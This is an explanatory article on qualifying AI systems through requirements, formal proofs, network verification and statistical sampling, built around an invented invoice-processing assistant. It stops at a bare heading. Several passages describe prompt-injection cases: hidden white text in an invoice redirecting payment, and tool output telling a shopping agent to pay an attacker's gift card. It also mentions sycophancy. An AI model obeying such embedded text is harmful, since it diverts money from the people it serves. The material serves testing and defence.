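# Qualifying AI systems with several kinds of evaluation, and keeping the negative results

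## What it means to qualify an AI system

Qualifying an AI system means deciding, on recorded evidence, whether it meets stated requirements for a stated use. The term comes from engineering. ISO/IEC/IEEE's vocabulary *Systems and software engineering* (2017) defines it both as demonstrating whether something can fulfil specified requirements and as determining whether a system is suitable for operational use. Both senses apply here. A system can pass every test its developers thought of and still be unsuitable for a buyer's intended use, so someone has to write down the requirements and the use before a test result means much.

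The practice of qualifying systems developed in aviation, nuclear power, medical devices and cars. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how it works in those fields. Engineers identify what could cause harm and change the design to remove or reduce each hazard. They write requirements for the critical behaviour based on the hazards that remain. Then they show that the specification matches the requirements and that the finished system matches the specification. They present the results in an assurance case, a structured document in which evidence supports small claims and an argument uses those claims to support a large one, such as that the system is acceptably safe.

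This procedure is harder to apply to systems that learn from data. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classical version depends on predictability, meaning that the same input produces the same output and that aircraft software stays unchanged after certification. A large language model has no full specification. Its developers train it on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word fragment, and find out afterwards what it can do. Its output can differ between two runs on the same input, and the vendor may update it without telling the company that relies on it. Lee and colleagues add that the older fields also dealt with uncertainty, including fallible operators and changing conditions. With AI, much more of the uncertainty appears after the design is finished.

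Even the vocabulary is unsettled. NIST, the US standards institute, invited comments until October 6, 2026 on the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation when it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for building customised assessments. NIST's *Outline* of a proposed standard on the same subject puts specific methods in an appendix because they are so diverse and some are immature.

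### An invented example: the invoice assistant

Suppose a company receives supplier invoices by email. An assistant built on a language model reads each invoice, extracts the supplier's name and the amount due, finds the supplier's bank account in the company's own register and prepares a payment. A clerk approves the larger payments. A payment server then sends the money, and an accounting ledger records it. The company sets four requirements:

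- R1: The system makes no payment above 5,000 euros without a recorded human approval, and server-side code enforces the limit.
- R2: The assistant extracts the amount wrongly on at most 1% of invoices from a named supplier population.
- R3: Text inside an invoice cannot change the payee account.
- R4: Payment, approval and ledger agree from end to end.

A requirement states what the system must do, or must never do, specifically enough that evidence can count for or against it. "The assistant reads invoices accurately" is inadequate because it doesn't say how accurately or which invoices. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that flags vague words such as "fast", escape clauses and missing acceptance criteria while the requirement is being written. The paper's procedure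 then refines a user's broad requirement into one with a metric and a threshold, and links it to the relevant tests.

A claim is a statement that a requirement is met, for example that the current version of the assistant meets R2. A check is any procedure that produces evidence about a claim, such as a test, a proof or an attack exercise. Evidence is the recorded result of a check, together with enough detail about how the check was run for an outsider to judge the result's worth. A claim is supported, refuted or unresolved, depending on the evidence so far.

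Verification, validation and certification are often used to mean qualification. Verification establishes whether a product conforms to its requirements. Validation establishes whether it satisfies its intended use and its users' needs. Both definitions follow the IEEE (2012) standard on verification and validation. Certification is an independent body's attestation that a product, service, organisation or person has met objective standards. Qualification is the decision for one use, and it draws on the other three where they exist. If the assistant meets R2 but the company also needed correct due dates, it passes verification but fails validation, and certification would not change that.

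The definition of certification comes from the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) first published in June 2023. The portfolio is a searchable collection of case studies in which organisations measured, evaluated and communicated whether an AI system met relevant criteria. DSIT names eight techniques: impact assessment, impact evaluation, bias audit, compliance audit, certification, conformity assessment, performance testing and formal verification. It places the last two at every stage from design to live operation. Most of the list concerns organisations and procedures, and neither adversarial testing nor integration testing has its own entry, so the list is a useful overview of the wider field but a poor test plan. DSIT also warns that including a case study does not mean the government endorses the technique or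 the organisation.

### Why the model alone is the wrong thing to qualify

The qualification decision applies to the configured system, which is a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and operating setting. For the invoice assistant, this includes the software that turns a PDF into text, the supplier register, the payment server and the clerk's approval screen. Lee and colleagues argue that safety properties cannot be assessed separately from this setting, because prompts, retrieved documents, tool interfaces and user workflows all shape what a model does.

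Experimental evidence supports this, though the effects vary between scaffolds and models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six language models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three scaffolds, meaning code that wraps a model and organises its work. Over 60,112 scored evaluations, two of the scaffolds barely changed the pooled scores. The third, map-reduce, splits a task among several model calls and combines their answers, and it lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points. Pooling the scores hid much larger changes. On one set of questions about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

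The mechanism was that the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question. The models handling the parts therefore answered an open question, and a final step converted their replies into a choice. In a separate experiment, changing only the question format shifted scores by roughly 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. So the study is weak evidence that scaffolds make models behave less safely. Across the data set, the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Gringras also used Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, as the main tool for building the test pipeline, and asks for an independent replication.

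Despite these caveats, the results show that a bare model's score did not predict the same model's score in a particular wrapper. Even the direction of the change depended on the model. A company choosing among models can reasonably start from published scores, but it cannot assume they will hold for its own invoice system. Gringras therefore concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

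### Five kinds of check

A deterministic check gives a system a fixed input, compares the result with an expected output, and returns a pass or a fail, which should be the same on every run. For example, a check can test whether the payment server refuses a payment of 5,000.01 euros when no approval is on record. These checks use few enough resources to repeat at every change to the code. Arief and colleagues run 449 of them against the 36 requirements for their own tool. Each check covers only the cases its author wrote down.

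Formal verification answers the broader question of whether a property holds for every input in a stated set. The engineer supplies a mathematical model of the system and a precise statement of the property. For R1, the property might be that no sequence of requests, whatever the amounts, leads to the release of more than 5,000 euros while the approval record is empty. Verification produces a proof or a counterexample, or sometimes no answer in the time available. A proof applies to the mathematical model, so its value depends on how closely that model matches the running software.

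For R2 the company needs to know how often errors occur. A statistical test estimates the error rate from a sample of invoices from the named suppliers, for which the correct amounts are already established. It also states the uncertainty of the estimate, often as an upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the data at a chosen level of confidence. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) claims that statistical analysis alone can settle the functional quality of an AI system, because the system is designed to draw statistical conclusions. That seems right for reading amounts, but it would be a mistake to apply it to R1, where the decision is made by ordinary server code.

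An adversarial test deliberately searches, as an attacker would, for inputs that make the system break a requirement, such as an invoice with a line of white text instructing the assistant to use a new bank account. The testers start with the requirement, a description of what an attacker could see and do, and a limit on time and attempts. They finish with either a working attack or a log of failed attempts. How much the failed attempts show about the system depends on the testers' skill and effort.

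Integration tests can find faults that appear only when the system's parts run together. The testers send an invoice for 7,200 euros through the assembled system, with its real tools, data and people, then compare the resulting payment order, clerk's approval and ledger entry. A payment server that retries after a timeout may pay twice while the ledger shows one payment, and no test of the language model alone would reveal the error. These tests are slow, so they cover few cases.

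*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots and other AI systems that act physically, classifies evidence differently, as formal, statistical, empirical or operational (gathered in real use). Each kind has a limit, such as the assumptions behind a proof or the sampling behind a statistical estimate. For the invoice assistant, the five kinds of check correspond to the requirements roughly as follows.

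| Requirement | Main kind of check | Other kinds that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| R1: human approval above 5,000 euros | Deterministic, formal | Adversarial (forged approvals), integration |
| R2: at most 1% wrong amounts | Statistical | Deterministic (known number formats) |
| R3: invoice text cannot change the payee | Adversarial | Deterministic (replays of known attacks), formal (the code that sets the account) |
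| R4: payment, approval and ledger agree | Integration | Deterministic (reconciliation rules) |

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, made a much larger table of this sort for European law. They group the Act's obligations for high-risk systems under eleven headings and attach methods to each. They label every method as either a control (a safeguard in the organisation or process, such as a human's power to override the system) or a test (such as red teaming, a form of adversarial testing). R1 needs both. The clerk's approval is a control, and the checks in the table test whether anything can get past it.

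### Why testing alone does not suffice

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that it would take too long to show by testing alone that a system is as reliable as a commercial aircraft must be. Catastrophic failures must be so rare that none is expected in the entire service life of all aircraft of one type. Those aircraft make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate can be no more than about one in 10⁹ hours. If a system has run for n hours without failing and the engineers know nothing else about it, the best prediction is that it has about a 50% chance of surviving another n hours. (One way to get this figure is to treat every hourly success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, which gives a chance of (n+1)/(2n+1), slightly over one half.) Showing a rate of one in 10⁹ hours by observation would therefore take about 10⁹ hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Even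 with a thousand copies running in parallel, it would take more than a century.

Aircraft do get certified, because engineers have plenty of other evidence about them. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if analysis of the design has made engineers 95% confident that a system contains no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. A manufacturer can therefore get confidence in the first 10⁵ hours of service from 10⁴ hours of failure-free testing, and experience in service then supports confidence in the following years. The argument still assumes that the future will resemble the past.

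It also assumes that somebody understands the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible at present for systems whose behaviour comes from training. They prefer to place little trust in the learned component and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can analyse. R1 follows this pattern. The server compares the amount of the payment order with 5,000 euros and looks for an approval, without needing to read the invoice, so R1 can hold even when the model misreads every document. Some requirements can't be guarded this way. A self-driving car's guard has to perceive the road, which usually takes another learned component. Similarly, no simple rule can tell whether the assistant read 1,250 euros correctly from a smudged scan.

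R2 tolerates one failure in 100, which is far less demanding than the aircraft figures and looser even than the rate of around one in 1,000 that Bloomfield and Rushby associate with "weak" assurance. At such modest levels, they write, statistical testing and operating experience with some supporting analysis can make a plausible case. Sampling can show that R2 is met, provided that the sample reflects the invoices that actually arrive and the answer key is correct. No number of successful runs would establish R1 or R3, because both are absolute requirements, worded as "no payment" and "cannot".

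### Negative results

Checks often fail to deliver the support their authors hoped for. A negative result, as used here, is any result that fails to support the claim under test. There are four kinds:

- A failed result is valid evidence against the claim: the server releases 6,000 euros with no approval on record.
- A flaky result is a verdict that changes between runs although nobody changed anything under test.
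- An inconclusive result is valid but too weak or too imprecise to decide the matter: 40 invoices without an error are far too few to establish a 1% limit.
- An invalid result has no bearing on the claim, because the check itself was faulty: the answer key listed amounts before tax.

Many tools record less than this. The tool that Arief and colleagues built has three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. Its default is at least cautious. If a requirement should be verified by a test but has no test linked to it, the tool marks it inconclusive, so missing evidence is never counted as compliance.

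In capability testing, "negative result" can mean nearly the reverse. Evaluators look for a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack, and a negative result can mean that they did not find it. One example claim in Lee and colleagues' account is that a model cannot perform a given harmful task, and this kind of negative result is evidence for that claim.

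## Deterministic and formal checks

Some requirements have a definite right answer in every case, so a program can check them without judgement or statistics. R1, the approval rule for payments above 5,000 euros, is one of these.

### Exact checks

The simplest deterministic check is an assertion, a statement that must be true at a given point in a test or a program. For example, after the payment server handles a request for 5,000.01 euros with no approval on record, the list of released payments must be unchanged. A schema check compares the form of data with a written template. The company might require every payment order to contain an amount with two decimal places, a currency code and an account number with valid check digits. This stops the assistant from sending a sentence where a number belongs, but it lets through an order for 1,520.00 euros that should have been for 1,250.00. A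 permission check determines what a program's credentials allow. The assistant's account should be able to create a draft payment but not to record an approval, and testers can check this by trying both.

Exact checks can also run on logs. An invariant is a condition that must always hold, such as "every payment above 5,000 euros was approved by a person, for that exact amount, before it was released". A script can check the whole ledger against this condition every night. This covers real traffic, including cases that no tester imagined, but it finds a violation only after the payment has been released.

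R1 can be tested exactly because ordinary code outside the language model enforces the limit. Testers can leave the model out and send requests straight to the server, including requests that the assistant would probably never make. The model's randomness then has no effect. If the testers also reset the database and the clock before each run, the verdict should always be the same. A starting set of cases might look like this:

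| Payment request | Approval on record | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000.00 euros | None | Released |
| 5,000.01 euros | None | Refused |
| 5,000.01 euros | For this payment | Released |
| 7,200 euros | For a different payment | Refused |
| 7,200 euros | Entered by the assistant's own account | Refused |
| 4,000 euros, raised to 9,000 before release | None | Refused |

The cases that should end in a release are included to catch a server that refuses everything, since such a server never breaks R1. For example, *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), a study of permission checks placed outside the language model, reports that full enforcement also blocked every legitimate privileged request from a user or a tool.

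In one of that paper's experiments, an agent asks to delete files and a gate allows or denies the request. The experimenters compare snapshots of the file system from before and after to see what the agent deleted, and ignore the gate's message when scoring the result. The company should likewise check the record of released payments, because a "payment refused" message doesn't establish that no money moved.

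### From test cases to a proof

Testing six cases leaves an unlimited number of others untested, including long sequences of requests in unusual orders. Formal verification can cover every case. For R1, it would work as follows.

The engineer first writes the property precisely enough for a machine to check: for every payment p, if p has been released and its amount is above 5,000 euros, then an approval for p exists.

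The next step is a mathematical model of the server. Its state consists of which payments exist, their amounts, their approvals and whether the server has released them. The operations submit, approve, amend and release change that state. Suppose the server compares the amount with the limit when the assistant submits a payment, and releases the money later.

The engineer also lists assumptions, which here might be that the approval table is accurate, all amounts are in euros and no other program holds the bank credentials.

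A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then looks for a violation of the property. There are three possible outcomes:

- Proved: no violation exists in the model under the stated assumptions.
- Counterexample: the solver returns a specific violation, which the engineer can replay on the real server.
- Unknown: the solver gives up or runs out of time.

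The solver would find a counterexample for this server. The assistant submits a payment of 4,000 euros, the server checks it, the assistant raises the amount to 9,000, and the server releases the payment. The engineers can fix the design by moving the check into the release operation and forbidding changes to payments already released.

A proof by induction then becomes possible. At the start the server has released nothing, so the property holds. Submitting and approving a payment release no money. Amending affects only unreleased payments, and a release goes ahead only if the amount is at most 5,000 euros or an approval exists. Since no operation can break the property, it holds after any number of operations in any order. (If the real server also lets a clerk withdraw an approval, the model needs that operation too, and the engineer has to decide what R1 means for money that has already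 left.)

### Bounding a small neural network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the products and, in many designs, replaces negative sums with zero, an operation called ReLU and written max(0, z). A verifier can push whole ranges of inputs through this arithmetic at once. Take a network with a single such unit:

f = max(0, 2a − b) − 1, where a lies in [0.4, 0.6] and b lies in [0.2, 0.4].

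The property to prove is that f is never above 0.

1. Doubling a gives a range of [0.8, 1.2].
2. The range of −b is [−0.4, −0.2]. Adding the lower ends and then the upper ends puts 2a − b in [0.4, 1.0].
3. Nothing in that range is negative, so max(0, 2a − b) also lies in [0.4, 1.0].
4. Subtracting 1 puts f in [−0.6, 0].

That proves the property for infinitely many inputs. If the engineer had asked whether f is always at most −0.1, the range would not have been enough to decide, but the input a = 0.6, b = 0.2 is a counterexample because it gives f = 0.

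The calculated range is often wider than the true one. For example, if x is in [0, 1], x − x is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as independent, so it adds [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and gets [−1, 1]. The property "x − x is at most 0.5" is true, but this range doesn't prove it, and no search will find a counterexample. The outcome is "unknown", which is an inconclusive result in a qualification record.

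One remedy is to split the input range. The calculation gives [−0.5, 0.5] for both x in [0, 0.5] and x in [0.5, 1], so two pieces are enough to prove the property. Proving "at most 0.1" would take ten. Splitting soon requires too much computation, because halving the range of each of n inputs produces 2ⁿ pieces, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. Verifiers therefore also track how each quantity depends on the inputs, using linear formulas as bounds, so that the two terms in x − x cancel.

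### What network verifiers can handle

Most of the leading tools combine linear bounds with selective splitting and run on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well 13 tools did on a shared set of problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, scores zero if it answers "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times in 16.

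The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (93.8%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the problems concern tiny sentence classifiers, and the tool solved all of them, which raises its overall rate somewhat. It solved 90.9% of the remaining problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | about 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
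| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG16 problems let only one pixel vary, while the designers of the transformer set removed every problem that a simple method could easily prove. Transformers are also harder to bound because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than a plain ReLU network. This difficulty is relevant to large language models, which are also transformers. The designers kept the competition's two transformers to two and three layers because larger ones are so hard to verify.

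The properties are also narrow. For the transformers, a typical one is that changing every pixel of a particular image by up to 1/255 of its range cannot change the predicted class. A network can have this property around many images and still be a poor classifier. These two transformers get only about 60% of ordinary test images right.

Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, or claimed a counterexample but failed to supply it. The winner had one such result. Agate had the most, 955, which its author blames on a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim of proof is harder to check and may stand unless another tool finds a counterexample. On the transformer problems, a tool called ACT claimed 200 proofs out of 200, far more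 than the winner. But that set contains almost no problems with known counterexamples, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would do just as well. Ladner and colleagues warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers, and name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

Results for language models are much more modest. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related technique to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, to test whether its next-word prediction stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the input. At one size of change, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. An earlier setting had certified 54%, but some of those certificates were wrong, so the calculation now includes a larger safety factor. Sampling found no wrong certificates at the new setting, which is useful evidence but weaker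 than a proof that the bounds are always valid.

### Proving the code around a language model

Engineers can get much further by proving things about the software between a language model and its tools. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) leaves the model unverified and treats it as an adversary that might output anything. The proof covers the scripts and the code that dispatches the model's requests. The proof of R1 above likewise allows any amounts in any order, so it holds whatever the assistant does.

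*LEANGUARD* (2026) applies this idea to customer-service agents. The company's policy is written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and a verifier allows a tool call only if it meets the policy's conditions. In one example, text hidden in a tool's output tells a shopping agent to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. On a benchmark of such tasks, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, while guarded agents made none. This is expected, since the guard enforces the same policy that defines a violation. A more informative result is that guarded agents completed about as many tasks as unguarded ones when they received feedback on refused calls.

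A guard also needs trustworthy facts. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into similar gates, lets a gate use only facts from real tool results and the user's messages, not the model's own claims. For the invoice assistant, the server should look up the approval itself and ignore any statement by the assistant that the clerk agreed.

The remaining weakness is the policy. As *NOMOS* points out, a gate with no judgement will enforce a defective rule exactly as written. R1 has at least two defects. It permits two payments of 3,000 euros for one invoice of 6,000. The formula in the proof also checks only whether an approval exists, so a clerk could approve 6,000 euros and the assistant could then raise the amount to 9,000. The log invariant described earlier requires the amounts to match, so it would catch the second defect but not the first.

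Solvers can find some of these mistakes before deployment. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model drafts rules for an agent, and the Z3 solver checks them for gaps and conflicts. Each counterexample prompts a revision. Someone must still specify what the rules are supposed to achieve, so the solver would find the split payment only if the specification said that the limit applies per invoice.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

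Some researchers want proof to be the main basis for trusting powerful AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a quantitative safety guarantee with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

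The argument for formal proof is that no feasible number of trials can show that catastrophic failures are rare enough, while a proof covers every situation in its model.

An AI system could produce a plan or a program together with a proof that this particular output is safe, and a small, trusted checker could then accept or reject the proof. The proof wouldn't have to cover the system's billions of learned parameters. Some software verification already works like this. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), a coding agent writes candidate proofs and submits them to Coq, a proof assistant, which returns an error message for each failure. An unreliable agent wastes time, but it can't get a false proof accepted unless Coq's core is faulty. Proofs should also become easier to produce as AI systems get better at mathematics.

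Finally, the world model can be probabilistic and allow for its own uncertainty, in which case the guarantee is an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Critics think this puts the hardest work into the world model and the specification. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, says formal methods assume that important properties can be specified and verified against a model or an implementation. Both assumptions are doubtful for a general-purpose AI system. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs concern symbols, and that strong guarantees about the physical world would need far better models and data than anyone has for the most worrying threats. For example, proving that a new molecule will harm nobody would require a mathematical model of the human body accurate enough to rule out harm. Even if the proof allowed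 for uncertainty, someone would have to show by experiment that the allowance was large enough.

Writing the specification is a separate problem, because "harm" has no agreed formal definition. A capable system that pursues a goal under an incomplete definition may find a harmful plan that the definition permits. Narrow rules such as R1 are easy to formalise but rule out very little of what people worry about.

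Defenders can fairly reply that testing also depends on assumptions, such as that the test cases resemble future ones, and that the assumptions in a formal world model are at least written down. But a written assumption can still be false, and a guarantee deserves no more confidence than the world model behind it. Much of the dispute is therefore about where people can write a specification and a world model that they have independent reasons to trust. They can do this for a payment server but currently not for reading invoices (R2). For an AI system acting freely among people, the critics seem to have the stronger argument so far.

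Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, take a position between the two. They expect severe problems of scale and specification in verifying large models directly, and would concentrate proof on components and interfaces whose correctness engineers can specify and check independently. A learned controller could then drive a vehicle while a monitor checks its behaviour and switches to a simpler, verified controller when necessary. The paper is a research agenda, so they argue for this division of labour but do not measure how well it works.

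### From the model to the deployed system

Even when a proof is correct and establishes the right property, the deployed system can differ from the mathematical model in small ways that matter.

Arithmetic is one source of difference, because many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers while computers round. In the small network above, f reaches exactly 0 when a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, so an upward rounding error in the last digit would break a property that the proof had established. Earlier VNN-COMP rules accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers specified one software version for running the networks and stopped using such borderline counterexamples to penalise proofs. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes the verdicts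 reproducible but that they still depend on the implementation.

The system's surroundings can also differ from the formal model used in a proof. The file-deletion experiment in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* includes a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another location. The link is inside the folder that the agent may change, but its target is outside. A proof that compares only the written path with the permitted folder would be valid but would miss the deletion of a file elsewhere. Similarly, if the formal model of the payment server treats each operation as finishing before the next begins, the proof doesn't cover two requests that arrive at the same moment.

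Systems also change after the proof. The proof of R1 would still hold if the language model were replaced, because it assumes nothing about that model. But it would no longer cover the whole system if engineers added a new way of releasing money and forgot to include it in the formal model.

*IDDMBSE* (Baras, Damera and colleagues, 2026) combines proof with evidence from the running system. Its tool for ground robots, VERITAS, has three modules, and a design must pass all of them. The formal module translates diagrams of the robot's behaviour into mathematical models and checks them against the requirements. The experimental module runs simulations to estimate failure rates where formal models are intractable. The runtime module monitors the deployed software and raises an alarm when it violates a requirement.

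In a demonstration, an optimiser planned routes for three robots that had to reach their goals while avoiding obstacles. It treated these conditions as constraints, so the planned routes satisfied them in a simplified, linear model of how the robots move. VERITAS then scored the routes the robots actually followed, giving a positive number if a robot met its conditions and a negative one if it didn't. Two robots passed, with scores of 0.199 and 0.999. The third scored −0.04, a slight violation, even though its planned route had met the conditions in the simplified model. The tool's developers report only this one demonstration, and they do not measure how many faults each module would catch alone.

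## Statistical tests

Compliance with R2, the 1% limit on wrongly extracted amounts, cannot currently be proved formally, so the company has to estimate the error rate from a sample.

### Planning the test

The company first defines the target population, the set of cases the claim will cover. Suppose this is every invoice that the 400 suppliers in its register will email over the next six months. Those invoices don't exist yet, so the testers sample invoices from the last six months and assume that the next six will be similar.

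A sampling rule determines which invoices enter the test. Drawing invoice numbers at random gives every invoice the same chance, while taking the first 300 in a folder might select only invoices from a single week or a few large suppliers. Reliability engineers call the pattern of inputs in real use the operational profile. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on evaluating safety-critical software, lists three conditions for a statistical claim: the test inputs follow the operational profile exactly, the software version never changes, and the testers detect every failure. According to the chapter, most software evaluations can't meet these conditions.

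The testers also need a scoring rule that settles, for example, whether it counts as an error when the assistant reports that it cannot read an amount. Imperfect scoring weakens the result, but the testers can calculate by how much. If the comparison script catches only 80% of wrong amounts, a clean test that seems to show an error rate below 1% only shows that the rate is below 1.25%.

Before anyone sees a result, the company fixes the threshold (1%), the confidence level (95%), the sample size and the number of errors it will tolerate. If it measured an error rate of 1.3% and then decided that 1.5% was good enough, it would be fitting the requirement to the system, and the stated confidence level would no longer describe how often a bad system passes. Repeating the test until the system passes causes the same problem.

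### The bound from a clean record

Suppose the assistant's true error rate is p and the runs are independent. The chance that it reads one invoice correctly is 1 − p, so the chance that it reads n invoices correctly in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper confidence bound at level c is the error rate at which this chance has fallen to 1 − c:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c, and therefore p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n).

At 95% confidence, any error rate above the bound would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The formula gives these sample sizes:

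| To put the failure rate below | Clean runs at 95% confidence | Clean runs at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If n runs are all clean, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For the earlier inconclusive result of 40 clean invoices, the exact bound is 7.2%. R2 requires 299 clean invoices.

The 95% means that a system that violates R2 would pass the 299-run test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the assistant under test meets R2, which also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

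If the company wants to tolerate one error, it has to count two ways for a bad system to pass: no errors, or exactly one. At an error rate of 1%, the combined chance is

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹,

which first drops below 5% at n = 473. One error therefore raises the requirement from 299 runs to 473.

Larger tests are also less likely to fail good systems. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5% meets R2 comfortably, but it will probably make at least one mistake in 299 invoices and so fail the test.

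| Errors allowed | Runs needed for R2 | Chance that a system with a 0.5% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |

The company has to choose a row in advance. If the testers plan for 299 runs, find one error and only then extend the sample to 473, a system with an error rate of exactly 1% gets two chances to pass. Its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

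### When runs are not independent

Invoices from the same supplier usually share a layout. If the assistant confuses the net and gross amounts on one of them, it will probably do the same on the next, so the second invoice adds little information.

To measure the effect, code each error as 1 and each correct reading as 0. Let ρ be the correlation between two invoices from the same supplier, and m the number of invoices per supplier. With independent runs, the variance of the total number of errors is n times the variance of one run. With clustering, each run also varies together with the m − 1 others from its supplier, and this multiplies the variance by

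1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the sample size by it gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

Suppose the testers collect 3,000 invoices, 100 from each of 30 suppliers, and the within-supplier correlation is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, which leaves about 504 effective cases. If the assistant makes no errors, the upper bound is about 0.6%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent runs would give. That still satisfies R2. But if the correlation were 0.2, the effective number would drop to 144 and even a perfect record would not be enough. (Putting an effective sample size into the clean-record formula is an approximation, and a clean record contains no errors from which to estimate ρ, so the value has to come from earlier data or a cautious guess.)

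Collecting more invoices from the same suppliers soon stops helping. With 30 suppliers and a correlation of 0.05, the effective number of cases cannot exceed 30/0.05 = 600, however many invoices are collected. Spreading the original 3,000 invoices over 300 suppliers, ten from each, gives about 2,070 effective cases.

All of this assumes that the 30 suppliers represent the 400 in the register. If R2 covered only those 30 and the testers sampled at random from each, differences between suppliers would add no uncertainty, because the sample would include every supplier R2 covered. The same data can therefore support a more precise claim about the 30 suppliers than about all 400.

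### NIST's advice on choosing a model

The same choice comes up with benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare language models. NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that might have been included. People often quote a single percentage without specifying which of the two it estimates.

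Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different error margins, according to NIST's summary, *New Report*. A common method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. This gives valid margins for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy the margins are too wide, because they allow for random selection of questions when the questions are fixed. Two models can therefore differ significantly on one benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

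Keller and colleagues also tried a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression that is common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. It estimates a capability for each language model and a difficulty for each question, and treats the difficulties as draws from a wider population. They tested it on simulated data and on 22 language models with three benchmarks. When the statistical model fitted the data well, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging, but had narrower margins of error. These narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data.

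A statistical model like this can also separate variation between repeated answers to the same question from variation between questions. A group of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic task, their results on the table problems varied less when they answered the same question again but more from one question to another. For the invoice assistant, a similar analysis could show whether errors come from a few difficult layouts, which the company might send to a clerk, or are scattered unpredictably across all layouts.

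NIST advises evaluators to choose a statistical model explicitly, to suit their goal and data, and to disclose its assumptions. It does not recommend one formula for every evaluation. For R2, following this advice would mean recording whether the claim concerns the sampled suppliers or all 400, how the testers handled clustering, and what value of ρ they used.

### Does software have a failure rate?

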